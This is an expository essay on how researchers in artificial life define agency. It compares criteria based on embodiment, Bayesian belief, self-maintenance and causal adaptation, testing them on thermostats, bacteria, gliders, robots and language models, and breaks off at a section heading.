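# Definitions of agency in artificial life: what embodiment and belief require of an agent

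## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial life is the study of life and lifelike behaviour by building systems that do some of what organisms do. Researchers hope to learn which features of life are general and which are particular to the organisms that happened to evolve on Earth. Christopher Langton, the computer scientist who named the field, called its subject "life as it could be". Bedau, in *Artificial life* (2003), divides the field into "soft" artificial life, which consists of simulations and other digital constructions; "hard" artificial life, which consists of robots and similar hardware; and "wet" artificial life, which attempts to make living systems out of biochemicals.

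Few of these objects are clearly alive, and it is hard to say what some of them are. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) describes potted plants on robotic wheels that roll towards sunny spots, and a culture of rat neurons that learned a navigation task after researchers connected it to a wheeled robot. Researchers share a rough description of an agent as something that acts, as opposed to something that things merely happen to. This description leaves open cases like the plant on wheels, where the agent could be the plant, the cart or the two together.

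Bedau describes the typical artificial life model as many simple agents that interact locally, while the modeller observes how the whole group behaves. An "agent" in such a model is any unit that the programmer chose to represent directly, so the word can apply to an ant, a shopper or a molecule.

Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, assumes that the same physical laws hold everywhere and determine everything that happens. The same laws then apply to a region of space with a human in it and a region without one, yet the two regions differ. Biehl's example is that the region without a human is usually much less dangerous. Many simulations satisfy the assumption by construction, because one update rule runs at every point of a grid. The rule alone does not determine which patches of the grid are agents, so a criterion for agents would have to state what makes a patch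 an agent.

Researchers disagree even about where a candidate agent ends and its surroundings begin. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009) that an observer can declare the table, pen, paper, computer and lamp in an office to be one "workplace" system, although no process holds them together. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, then that observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent must draw its own boundary. Abel and colleagues conclude nearly the reverse, that whether something is an agent always depends on a choice of boundary,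 along with several other choices.

### Two demands on an agent

Much of the disagreement over criteria concerns two requirements. One is that an agent be embodied in an environment and interact with it. A system's environment is everything outside it that can affect it or be affected by it, and their coupling is the influence each has on the other. An embodied system is coupled to its environment through a body. Definitions differ on what counts as a body. Flesh and metal clearly qualify, but it is much less clear whether a moving pattern on a simulated grid does.

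The other requirement is that an agent have beliefs of its own. It comes from the philosophy of action, where an agent acts for reasons, which are usually explained by citing what the agent wanted and believed. The survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) observes that on this view the status of artificial systems is unclear, because it is uncertain whether they have internal states that could support attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. It then distinguishes the philosopher's agent from the "agent" of artificial intelligence, which is a computational entity.

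The demands for embodiment and belief have been in tension. Barandiaran and colleagues trace the boom in definitions of agency to the robotics and behaviour modelling of the 1990s. They say the word appealed to researchers because it let them talk about a behaving system without endless arguments over "representations", "intentions" and "mind". Embodied agency thus attracted these researchers largely because they could study it and leave belief for later. Some biologists and philosophers think the word cannot be used this way. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, objects that "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and that nobody has shown how to extend it to organisms to which those concepts do not apply. Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist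 at Trinity College Dublin, holds in the same essay that all living organisms can be genuine causes of what they do. He defines agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own, which leaves open whether a reason must involve a belief.

Embodiment and belief are logically independent requirements. A stone in a river is in constant physical exchange with the water, but few people would say it has beliefs. Conversely, Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, note that a machine with no outputs, and so no influence on its actual environment, can still have states that can consistently be read as beliefs.

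### State, input, output and Bayes' rule

Defining what would make a machine's states beliefs requires a few formal terms. A system's state is its internal condition at a given moment. An input is whatever reaches the system from outside during one time step, and an output is whatever it sends back. Biehl and Virgo use a model called a stochastic Moore machine, in which the current state and the input together determine the probabilities of the next state, while the output depends only on the current state. They consider this model general enough to cover the digital computers that control most artificial agents.

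Suppose a probe floats in a pond that is either rich or poor in algae. Once a minute, a sensor reports "algae" or "none", and this report is the input. A counter inside the probe starts at zero, goes up by one at each report of "algae" and goes down by one at each report of "none". The count, $n$, is the state. The output is a lamp on top of the probe, which is lit whenever $n$ is above zero.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence $e$ should shift the probability of a hypothesis $h$:

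$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and $P(h \mid e)$ is the posterior, its probability after the evidence. $P(e \mid h)$ is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and $P(e)$ is the overall probability of the evidence.

Let the hypothesis be that the pond is rich, with a prior of 0.5. Let the sensor report algae 80% of the time in a rich pond and 20% of the time in a poor one. After one report of algae, the probability that the pond is rich is

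$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

This posterior is the prior for the next minute. A second report of algae raises the probability to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, while a report of "none" returns it to 0.5. Each report of algae multiplies the odds of a rich pond by four, and each report of "none" divides them by four. The probability of a rich pond therefore depends only on $n$, the number of algae reports minus the number of "none" reports, and equals $4^n/(4^n+1)$.

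A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states of the world, such as "0.8 rich, 0.2 poor". This is much narrower than belief in the ordinary sense, since it involves no words, conviction or awareness. An interpretation map is a function that assigns a belief state to each internal state of a system, as the formula $4^n/(4^n+1)$ does for the counter. Biehl and Virgo require that if the present state maps to some belief, the next state must map to the Bayesian posterior of that belief, given the input that arrived in between. The counter meets this requirement. If the counter stopped at 3, this particular map would fail, because a fourth straight report of algae would leave the count unchanged, while Bayes' rule gives a slightly higher probability.

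Beliefs can pass the test and still be false. Biehl and Virgo require only that the reasoning be consistent, which it can be even if the sensor is broken and the pond is poor. The test also allows more than one reading of the same counter. Someone who assumes the sensor is right nine times in ten can read the counter using $9^n/(9^n+1)$, and that reading is also consistent.

### Three senses of "its own beliefs"

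The phrase "beliefs of its own" can mean at least three things, and the probe separates them.

An observer on the bank who can see only the lamp may find it useful to attribute to the probe a belief that the pond is rich, and may use that belief to guess what the lamp will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the name "intentional stance" to predicting a system by treating it as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it. A system whose behaviour matches that of a rational agent is an as-if agent, whether or not it is "truly" an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) takes the purest form of this approach, interpreting only a system's outward behaviour and making no reference to its internal state. If only behaviour counts, two probes whose lamps would respond identically to every series of reports have identical beliefs, even if they work differently inside.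 In Quanta Magazine's essay, Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, insists that acting as if one were an agent is different from being one. Followers of Dennett tend to doubt that the distinction is so sharp.

A different claim is that the count inside the casing carries the belief, so it matters what the parts are doing. To test this claim, we need to know the system's states and the rule by which they change, then check that under some interpretation map the beliefs assigned to those states change consistently with Bayes' rule. Biehl and Virgo distinguish their proposal from Dennett's on this point, since Dennett asks whether talk of beliefs improves our predictions, while they ask whether the physical dynamics are consistent with such talk. They admit that knowing the physical dynamics is a strong assumption. Their proposal ties the belief to something inside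 the system, but an interpreter still supplies the model of the pond, as the two readings of the counter show.

The probe has nothing to lose in either of these senses, since it floats just as well with a misleading count as with an accurate one. Now suppose that it runs on algae, and starts its engine and moves on whenever the lamp goes out. A run of false readings can then strand it in barren water with a flat battery. The belief is now the probe's own in the sense that errors affect the probe's survival. The usual term for what is at stake is viability, the range of conditions within which a system can continue to exist. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, complain that theorists have given most of their attention to cases where someone defines this range from outside, and very little to the more natural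 case where it arises from the individual's own organisation. This matters for belief too, because if a programmer decrees that a simulated creature dies when a number called "energy" reaches zero, it is far from clear that the stakes are the creature's rather than the programmer's.

### When a definition is too loose or too strict

A condition is necessary for agency if every agent meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is an agent. Being a distinct thing of some kind is necessary on nearly every account, but it is not sufficient. A soap bubble, to use Biehl's example, holds together as an entity but is not an agent. A definition should list conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

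A definition is too loose when its conditions are not sufficient, so it includes things that it plainly should not. This usually happens when the definition relies on goals. Abel and colleagues observe that one can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If any goal an observer can think of counts, requiring a goal excludes nothing. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) finds that AI researchers use much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

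A definition is too strict when one of its conditions is not necessary. Some biologists reserve agency for humans because only humans deliberate consciously. Others extend it further but exclude bacteria, because bacteria seem unable to represent anything, while many authors in artificial life regard a bacterium as the minimal agent. Whether these restrictions are too strict depends on whether one already counts bacteria as agents, and using a definition to settle that would be circular. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. A definition has to respect how scientists and ordinary speakers use the word and be precise enough to apply, and they offer theirs as a proposal that may need revision once people try it out.

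Biehl proposes a more modest check that avoids some of the circularity. A definition fails if none of its candidates for agency could do something that at least some acknowledged agents do, such as grow or consist of several parts. For Biehl, real evidence would be a definition that correctly predicted when a beaker of chemicals would give rise to a bacterium. That would earn the definition some trust, at least among people who accept that bacteria are agents, but Biehl does not expect such a test soon.

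Apart from including too much or too little, a definition of agency can fail by relying on terms that are about as hard to define as agency itself. Pattie Maes, in a definition that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, called an agent a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals" in a complex, dynamic environment. To apply this to a robot, we would first need to know what it is for a robot to try, or to have a goal.

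### Six test systems

Six systems, some trivial and some in real dispute, give a definition the chance to go wrong in either direction.

- A gas in a sealed container is a crowd of molecules that bounce off one another and off the walls. The container keeps the gas in one place, and the gas did not make the container.
- A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, switches a heater on when the room is too cold and switches it off again when the room is warm enough. Its owner chooses the setting, and the device lasts no longer for getting the temperature right.
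- A bacterium in water with more sugar on one side swims in short runs, tumbling into a new random direction between them, and tumbles less often while the sugar is increasing, so that on average it climbs towards the food. It uses the food to power its movement and to rebuild its own parts, including the membrane around it.
- In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead, a live cell survives a step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so that no fixed set of cells makes it up.
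- A small wheeled robot, such as the Khepera that researchers use in laboratory arenas, has sensors for nearby obstacles and light, and a fixed controller that turns each set of readings into wheel speeds. It can avoid walls and approach a lamp, but somebody else charges its battery, and its controller never changes with experience.
- A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and other software can carry out commands that it writes, for instance to search the web, run code or send a message. It has no robotic body and cannot pick up an umbrella, but, as *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) points out, it could text a person to take one, or signal the controller of a car's roof window to close it.

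## Sensing, acting and having a body

The loosest definitions of an agent come from artificial intelligence in the 1990s, when researchers wanted a word for robots and programs that respond to their surroundings. One of the best known is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. An effector is any part a system uses to change its environment, such as a wheel or a heater switch.

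Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" sensing its environment and acting on it, which includes almost anything. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, object that every program is an agent if we call its input "sensing", its output "acting" and whatever supplies the input and receives the output its "environment". A program that adds two numbers would perceive the numbers and act by printing their sum. Russell and Norvig may not have considered this a problem, since they offered the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and denied that it divides the world into agents and everything else. But their definition doesn't help us decide whether a borderline case, such as a potted plant on wheels, is an agent.

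Pattie Maes, of MIT's Media Lab, added goals and said more about the environment. Her 1995 definition describes autonomous agents as computational systems that live in "some complex dynamic environment", sense and act there autonomously, and thereby "realize a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed". Her earlier definition referred to a system that "tries" to fulfil its goals, whereas this one only requires us to know what the designers built the robot to do. A bacterium no longer qualifies, since nobody designed it and it is not a computational system in any ordinary sense. According to Franklin and Graesser, it is also unclear whether the new wording excludes a program that prints a company's pay cheques.

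In a 1995 paper on agents and environments as interacting dynamical systems, Randall Beer required an agent to be an embodied system in long-term interaction with its environment. Requiring long-term interaction excludes a program that runs once and stops. The word "embodied" may exclude many more systems or none, depending on what counts as a body.

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They reviewed ten definitions then in use, repeatedly asking whether each would exclude a payroll program, and then proposed their own with six conditions. Under their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it. It does this over time and in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it will sense later.

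### The thermostat and the payroll program

Franklin and Graesser say that a thermostat "satisfies all the requirements" and that a payroll program fails two of them. The table applies the conditions one at a time.

| Condition | Thermostat | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|
| Is part of an environment | Hangs in the room it heats | Runs in a company's office |
| Senses it | Measures the air temperature | Reads hours worked and rates of pay |
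| Acts on it | Switches the heater on and off | Prints cheques |
| Does so over time | Runs day and night | **Fails:** runs once, then waits for someone to call it again |
| Pursues its own agenda | Keeps the room at a temperature that somebody else chose | Pays the staff, as its programmers intended |
| Affects what it senses later | The heater warms the air that it measures | **Fails:** this month's cheques do not normally change next month's hours |

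The thermostat counts as an agent because Franklin and Graesser read "its own agenda" broadly, to include goals designed in by another agent as well as the drives that evolution gave to animals. If an agenda had to originate with the system that pursues it, the thermostat would fail, and so would a Khepera robot and nearly all software. But the broad reading does little to separate the thermostat from the payroll program, which also has a designed-in goal. Franklin and Graesser accept the thermostat without much enthusiasm, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes. None of their conditions involves belief, so they need not decide whether a thermostat believes that the room is cold.

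The payroll program is excluded mostly because it lacks feedback, and that exclusion is fragile. Franklin and Graesser say only that its output would not "normally" affect what it senses later. An employee who gets a disappointing cheque may well work overtime, and the extra hours will appear in next month's input. The requirement of acting over time is also easy to meet. Franklin and Graesser themselves ask, when discussing a definition from IBM, what would happen if the program called itself on a certain day of the month. A programmer could arrange this and also have the program check the company's bank balance and postpone some payments when the balance is low. Each month's payments would then lower the balance that the program reads the next month. The modified program would still be a payroll program with a few extra lines of code, but it seems to meet every condition.

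This would probably not trouble Franklin and Graesser, who expected their definition to fail "around the edges". They make a similar distinction between two spell checkers. One that a writer runs on a finished document is typically not an agent, but one that monitors the writer's typing and corrects mistakes on the fly "might well be". Whether a program counts as an agent therefore depends on how it is connected to its surroundings, even when the task is the same.

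The same reasoning applies to several other systems, though these verdicts are inferences from the definition. The pond probe that only lights a lamp fails, unless the light feeds the algae. The version that starts its engine and moves to new water passes. A Khepera robot passes because each turn of its wheels changes its next sensor readings. A language model that answers one question and stops looks much like the payroll program. If other software carries out the model's commands and returns the results as new input, the model and software together pass for the same reason as the thermostat.

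Franklin and Graesser's definition has two awkward consequences. First, a system is an agent only with respect to some environment, so they hold that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. Second, one system can contain several agents. Herbert, a mobile robot that Rodney Brooks built, has a layered control system, and each layer senses and acts to do its own job. Franklin and Graesser conclude that every layer meets their requirements, so several agents control Herbert. They say the same of Sumpy, a program that looks after a Unix file system. Its parts move through the directories, compress files, back them up and put Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy, and each part counts as an agent alongside Sumpy itself.

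Critics in artificial life think that sensing and acting in a loop is too weak a criterion for agency, however it is worded, because a thermostat meets it but does nothing to keep itself in existence. Others have looked to the body for the missing requirement.

### What the word "embodied" adds

Brooks made the best-known demand for physical robots in a 1990 paper, *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. Ziemke, in *Are Robots Embodied?*, quotes its "physical grounding hypothesis" that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world. To ground them, Brooks wrote, builders must connect the system to the world "via a set of sensors and actuators".

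Ziemke describes John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 as part of the background to this demand. Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese in a locked room with a set of English instructions. People outside pass notes in Chinese under the door, and the person inside follows the instructions and passes back other Chinese symbols. If the instructions are good enough, the people outside may think a Chinese speaker wrote the replies, yet the person in the room understands none of the Chinese. Searle thought programs are in the same position because nothing causally connects their symbols to the things the symbols are supposed to stand for. A robot with a camera and wheels has at least some such connections.

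Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks in 1993 in *Intelligence without Robots*, arguing that software environments are enough. Franklin took a similar position in 1997. In a passage that Ziemke quotes, he allows that software with "no body in the usual physical sense" can be intelligent, so long as it is embodied in the sense of being coupled to its environment. The software agent Sumpy, for example, senses its surroundings with the Unix command that lists files and moves by changing directory. When it compresses a file, the file gets smaller, and Sumpy can detect the difference.

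Brooks and Etzioni were arguing about intelligence, and the answer might be different for agency. If an agent only has to act on its surroundings and register the results, Sumpy has as good a claim to being an agent as Herbert. Anyone who insists that the surroundings be physical needs a further reason. Brooks's reason was that a system's representations need grounding in the physical world, which matters a good deal if agents must have beliefs but much less if they only have to act.

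Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues observe in *On Bots and Bacteria* that if some lifelike behaviour requires a physical body, it is unlikely to be produced in simulation, yet producing lifelike behaviour outside physical media is one of artificial life's central aims. They therefore define embodiment without mentioning matter. A system $X$ is embodied in an environment $E$ if there are "perturbatory channels" between them, meaning that whenever both exist, some of $E$'s possible states can disturb the state of $X$, and some of $X$'s possible states can disturb the state of $E$.

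Quick and colleagues took as their model the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which reaches food by runs and tumbles although its receptors cannot tell which direction a chemical comes from. The cell constantly produces phosphoryl groups, which promote tumbling when they reach the motors of the flagella, the filaments that drive the cell. Contact with an attractive chemical suppresses their production. Quick and colleagues point out that this simple arrangement works over five orders of magnitude of nutrient concentration.

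They then tried to reproduce the relationship on the web with a Java program called Phenomorph. Its core is a one-dimensional cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off and change according to a simple rule. Keywords chosen by the user take the place of nutrients. Visiting a page that contains them stimulates the automaton, and its overall level of activity determines how likely the program is to "run" or "tumble", both by following links. When the paper was written, Phenomorph responded to features of its environment in a variety of ways but could not yet home in on information as a bacterium homes in on food.

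Phenomorph may not satisfy the definition it was meant to illustrate. When it follows a link, it changes which page it reads next but leaves the pages as they were. It therefore affects its own later input, as Franklin and Graesser require, but it seems to disturb the state of the web only through things like entries in a server's log. If those count, the definition requires very little for embodiment.

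Quick and colleagues themselves supplied the most awkward case for the minimal definition, in related work that Ziemke (2003) discusses in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*. The wind constantly disturbs a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, and the outcrop disturbs the flow of the wind, so under the minimal definition the outcrop is embodied in the tundra. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complains that nobody seems able to define embodiment in a way that excludes trivial cases like this. He objects to the minimal definition because every system is coupled to its environment in one way or another.

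A machine with no outputs would fail the minimal definition, but the condition barely narrows what counts as an agent if it excludes only such unusual cases. The gas in a sealed container qualifies, since heat passes through the walls in both directions.

Quick and colleagues answer that embodiment comes in degrees. They suggest measuring the complexity of the whole relationship between a system and its environment, including how much information the channels between them can carry and how much computation the interaction involves. A bacterium would then presumably score much higher than a rock, but this depends on which states one counts. Air molecules strike every grain on the outcrop's surface, and a measure that counted all these collisions might give the granite an enormous capacity. To rank the bacterium higher, one would have to say in advance that the collisions are irrelevant and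 the chemistry of the bacterium's receptors is relevant, and the minimal definition gives no grounds for saying so.

Another, more modest defence is that the definition covers only embodiment, so a rock can be embodied without being an agent, provided that an agent has to meet other conditions as well. This keeps the definition from being absurd, but only those other conditions then distinguish agents from things like rocks.

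### From granite to living bodies

Ziemke collected six notions of embodiment from the literature and ordered them roughly from loose to strict. He asked what kind of body cognition needs, so applying these notions to agency goes beyond his question.

The loosest notion of embodiment is structural coupling, the idea behind the minimal definition. Historical embodiment also requires that a system's present fit with its environment result from earlier interaction with it. In Riegler's version, a system is embodied if it has gained competence in the environment where it developed. Living things in general meet this condition, and Riegler thinks a computer program could too, if it arose through self-organisation rather than explicit design.

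Physical embodiment requires a material body. This excludes software but again includes the granite, along with tables and chairs. A stricter version adds Brooks's requirement of sensors and motors, which might exclude the furniture. Ziemke declines to treat it as a separate notion because he finds it hard to say what sensors and motors are, or how they differ from other channels of disturbance. This difficulty affects all the definitions in the family that begins with Russell and Norvig's. Wind wears granite away, and light changes the voltage in a robot's photocell, but most people would call only the photocell a sensor. This is probably because something else in the robot uses the voltage. If so, the definition must also explain what using a signal means.

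Physical and historical embodiment also prevent a strict ranking of the kinds of embodiment, as Ziemke notes, because neither includes the other. Riegler's self-organised program has a history but no body. The typical robot is physically embodied, but it lacks the right kind of history because people designed it.

Ziemke's next notion, "organismoid" embodiment, requires a body that resembles an organism's in form or in what it can sense and do. The resemblance can be slight. Researchers studying how crickets approach a song fitted a Khepera robot with two microphones, set as far apart as a cricket's ears. The robot was otherwise nothing like a cricket, but the spacing reduced the internal processing it needed to respond to particular sound frequencies. This is perhaps the clearest example of what a body can contribute that a program alone lacks. The resemblance is much closer in Cog, a humanoid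 robot that Brooks and colleagues built on the theory that human-level cognition needs something like a human body. A common argument for this theory is that people understand abstract ideas through bodily ones, so a robot without a gripper might never understand what it is to grasp an idea. Ziemke adds that we cannot tell from this argument which bodily differences matter, or why.

Organismic embodiment, the strictest of these notions, applies only to living bodies. Ziemke traces it to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who pointed out that a watchmaker makes the parts of a watch first and then assembles them, whereas an animal grows its parts outwards from a single cell. Von Uexküll also held that a machine follows human rules, which only humans can change or repair, while an organism contains its own. On this view, no robot so far is embodied in the required sense. Ziemke does not rule out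 artificial systems that would be, and mentions self-repairing materials as a possible route. He also sees a drawback in the notion, which is that if every living thing has the right kind of body, it does not help explain what is special about the cognition of humans and other higher animals.

Ziemke's remaining notion, social embodiment, concerns how posture, gesture and facial expression contribute to social interaction. It is largely independent of the other five and is of little help in deciding which systems have bodies.

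It is hard to choose a notion from this list for a definition of agency, because the loose ones include rocks and the strict one excludes every robot, whatever the robot does. Having a body also doesn't settle the question from the thermostat example of whether a system does what it does because of the results.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy were its actions to have different effects. For example, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water about as well as a valve would, but it would stay the same size if the pipe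 were wider. The example shows that looking at what a system actually does is not enough to identify an agent, because the result may be an accident.

Their smallest worked example is a mouse in a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. There is ice on the ground, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead. The probability is

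$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

Choosing left gives it the remaining 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese will go right.

If the cheese moves so that $q = 0.1$, going right succeeds only 30% of the time and going left 70%, so a mouse that learns of the change will switch to the left. It will also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets worse, so that $p = 0.25$ and the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose. If both changes happen at once, they cancel out and right is again the better choice. A mouse that tracks these changes is adapting to the effects of its own choices.

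Two further experiments identify the mouse's goal. In one, the experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, for instance by giving out cheese at random regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which indicates that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. In the other, the experimenter breaks the link between choice and position, for instance by carrying the mouse to a random square. Moving the cheese should then not affect which way the mouse tries to go. An algorithm can use results like these to label the choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal.

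This improves on definitions that require a goal but let an observer supply it. If someone claims that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, an experimenter can now test the claim. The mouse must be able to learn of the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine many repeated trials. A change that persists across trials gives the mouse a chance to adapt, and the experimenter observes its behaviour once the learning has settled. A change made in a single trial after that would prove nothing, because the mouse could not have known about it.

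Franklin and Graesser counted the thermostat as an agent, but Kenton and colleagues conclude that on its own it is not one, because it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. If somebody replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch the device on when the room was too cold, making the room colder still. If the designers had known that the device would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was too warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore does adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count that larger system as an agent.

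They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. For example, a simulated mouse might be trained while the cheese is usually on the right. When training ends, the programmers fix its behaviour permanently. If the cheese is then usually on the left, the mouse will keep choosing right and get the cheese 30% of the time for as long as the program runs. Retraining would teach it to go left, so the training process passes the test, but the trained program generally does not.

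Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it is revealing because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. This view has some merit, since it explains why a thermostat seems purposeful although nothing inside it would respond if it stopped serving its purpose.

It is less clear that the thermostat and its designers together should count as an agent. The designers adapt when the heater changes, and they would pass the test without the thermostat. By the same reasoning, a hammer and its makers would form an agent, because the makers would have produced a different tool if nails had been made of glass. The bacterium is an even harder case. If sugar became poisonous, an individual bacterium might well keep swimming towards it, while natural selection could produce a population that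 swam away after many generations. Under the test, the lineage would then be an agent but the single cell perhaps would not, even though many researchers in artificial life regard the cell as the minimal agent.

The verdict also depends on what counts as changing a policy. If a policy is a rule that gives an output for every possible history of inputs, then a mouse that learns has a single fixed policy too. Its rule includes instructions such as "after many failures on the right, go left". The mouse changes its policy only if we define the policy as the rule it follows within one trial and treat earlier trials separately. That division is natural when an experimenter puts the mouse back in the middle square for each trial. A creature that lives one continuous life has no such trials, so somebody has to decide how to separate its learning from its acting.

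The number of agents can also depend on how a system is described. In a common reinforcement learning setup, a component called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. When the model includes all the variables, Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different goals. The critic's goal is to estimate rewards accurately, and the actor's is only to choose actions the critic rates highly. When the model includes fewer variables, they find one agent whose goal is to get reward. They consider both descriptions accurate, which fits the view of Abel and colleagues that agency depends on a choice of boundary.

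Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms give correct results, but only under some strong assumptions. One is that agents always choose optimally, even after the experimenter has changed how the world works, which is a demanding assumption for an animal such as a mouse. Another is that only decisions respond to changes in the way the algorithms detect. Under that assumption, anything the algorithms label as a decision must be one. The proof therefore cannot show whether something that is not an agent might respond in the same way, which a sceptic about the definition would want to know.

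### Is a sense of embodiment necessary?

The causal test does not require a body. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis in logic at the University of Amsterdam, argues that agency does require at least a *sense* of embodiment, because an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the external world it inhabits. On Miller's view, a thinking thing must believe that it is embodied to be an agent at all, and actual embodiment is what gives it agency over the physical world. Requiring a belief in one's own embodiment combines two demands that researchers have tended to keep separate, one for a body and one for beliefs.

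Miller distinguishes between being a body, having a body and being embodied. To be a body is to be a connected piece of matter. To have a body, a thinking thing must also be able to sense the external world, and to be embodied, it must also be able to move some things in that world directly. A person born without any senses would be a body but would not have one. Someone could remove this person's brain and keep it alive in a laboratory without the person ever noticing. Miller says the rest of the body would matter no more to such a thinker than googly eyes stuck on a server. A person who can see and hear but has complete paralysis, including of the eyes, has a body but is not embodied.

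The paralysed person shows why Miller needs the weaker requirement, a sense of embodiment rather than actual embodiment. A paralysed person can still decide to count backwards from a hundred or compose a letter, and it would be odd to deny that the person is doing something. If agency required actual embodiment, we would have to deny it. The person presumably does have a sense of embodiment, having lived in a body and still seeing and hearing from one. But it is doubtful whether this belief makes the counting an action, because the counting would seem just as deliberate if the person had somehow lost all conviction of having a body.

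In the thesis, Miller allows that some AI models are already low-level agents, and that a program can be an agent within a limited world, such as that of a simple game, though its agency will be as limited as that world.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes the best case against requiring a body, though it was not written in reply to Miller. It builds on the causal test to define "functional agency", which has three conditions. A system must be able to choose actions that serve an objective, using information from its environment. It must represent how actions relate to outcomes. When that relation changes, it must be able to adapt so that it does at least as well as before. The definition requires neither a body nor a belief in having one, but it still excludes some systems, such as the thermostat, which cannot adapt.

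Functional agency also comes in degrees, and the grading gives Miller some support. A large language model adjusts its answers to the conversation so far, but under this grading it counts as capturing only correlations between prompts and responses. A self-driving car and a robotic gripper get a higher grade because they model what will happen if they steer, brake or tighten their grip. It is suggestive that the systems with bodies rank higher here, but the gripper may do so simply because it can intervene and observe the result. A language model with software tools can do that without a body, for example by editing a program, running it and reading the error message.

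Miller narrows the gap further by not requiring the parts that sense and act to be attached to the part that thinks. Miller would call a smart-home device embodied if it thinks, can sense its surroundings and can directly control lights and fans across the room. A language model connected to a camera and to the motor of a car's roof window would then have a fair claim to be embodied too, if language models think. Whether a model that only edits files is acting on an external world is still disputed, and Brooks and Etzioni left much the same question unresolved in 1993.

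## Agents as self-maintaining systems that regulate their own interactions

Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a system that keeps itself in existence, partly by controlling how it interacts with its surroundings. They base this definition on differences like the one between a bacterium, which will starve if it swims away from its food, and a thermostat, which will last just as long if it keeps a room at the wrong temperature.

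They start with a description they expect to be uncontroversial, that an agent acts by itself in a particular environment and that some goal or norm governs what it does there. A norm is a standard by which an interaction can succeed or fail, and for simple systems they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. They draw three conditions from it. The system must be distinct from its environment (individuality), it must be the source of its activity (interactional asymmetry), and that activity must succeed or fail by a norm that comes from the system itself (normativity).

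### Individuality

Barandiaran and colleagues think individuality takes more than holding together without an observer's help. The strong force binds an atomic nucleus this way, and gravity keeps planets in orbit around a star. The parts of a clock are physically linked, but which of them belong to it "as a clock" depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. Similarly, they argue that people usually call a robot an agent because its mechanical structure makes it a single movable thing and because it does something its designer considers useful, not because of anything it does to make itself an individual.

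The contrast comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1968 that people give an artefact its identity, which lasts only as long as somebody remembers it, whereas a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". A cell's identity is its own because of its chemistry. Metabolism constantly replaces the cell's molecules, including those of its membrane, so the cell persists as a network of reactions rather than as a particular collection of matter.

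Barandiaran and colleagues note that an individual in this sense may still need a community of other agents to develop and survive. A newborn kitten would die without its mother, but the kitten's own metabolism builds and repairs its body.

### Interactional asymmetry

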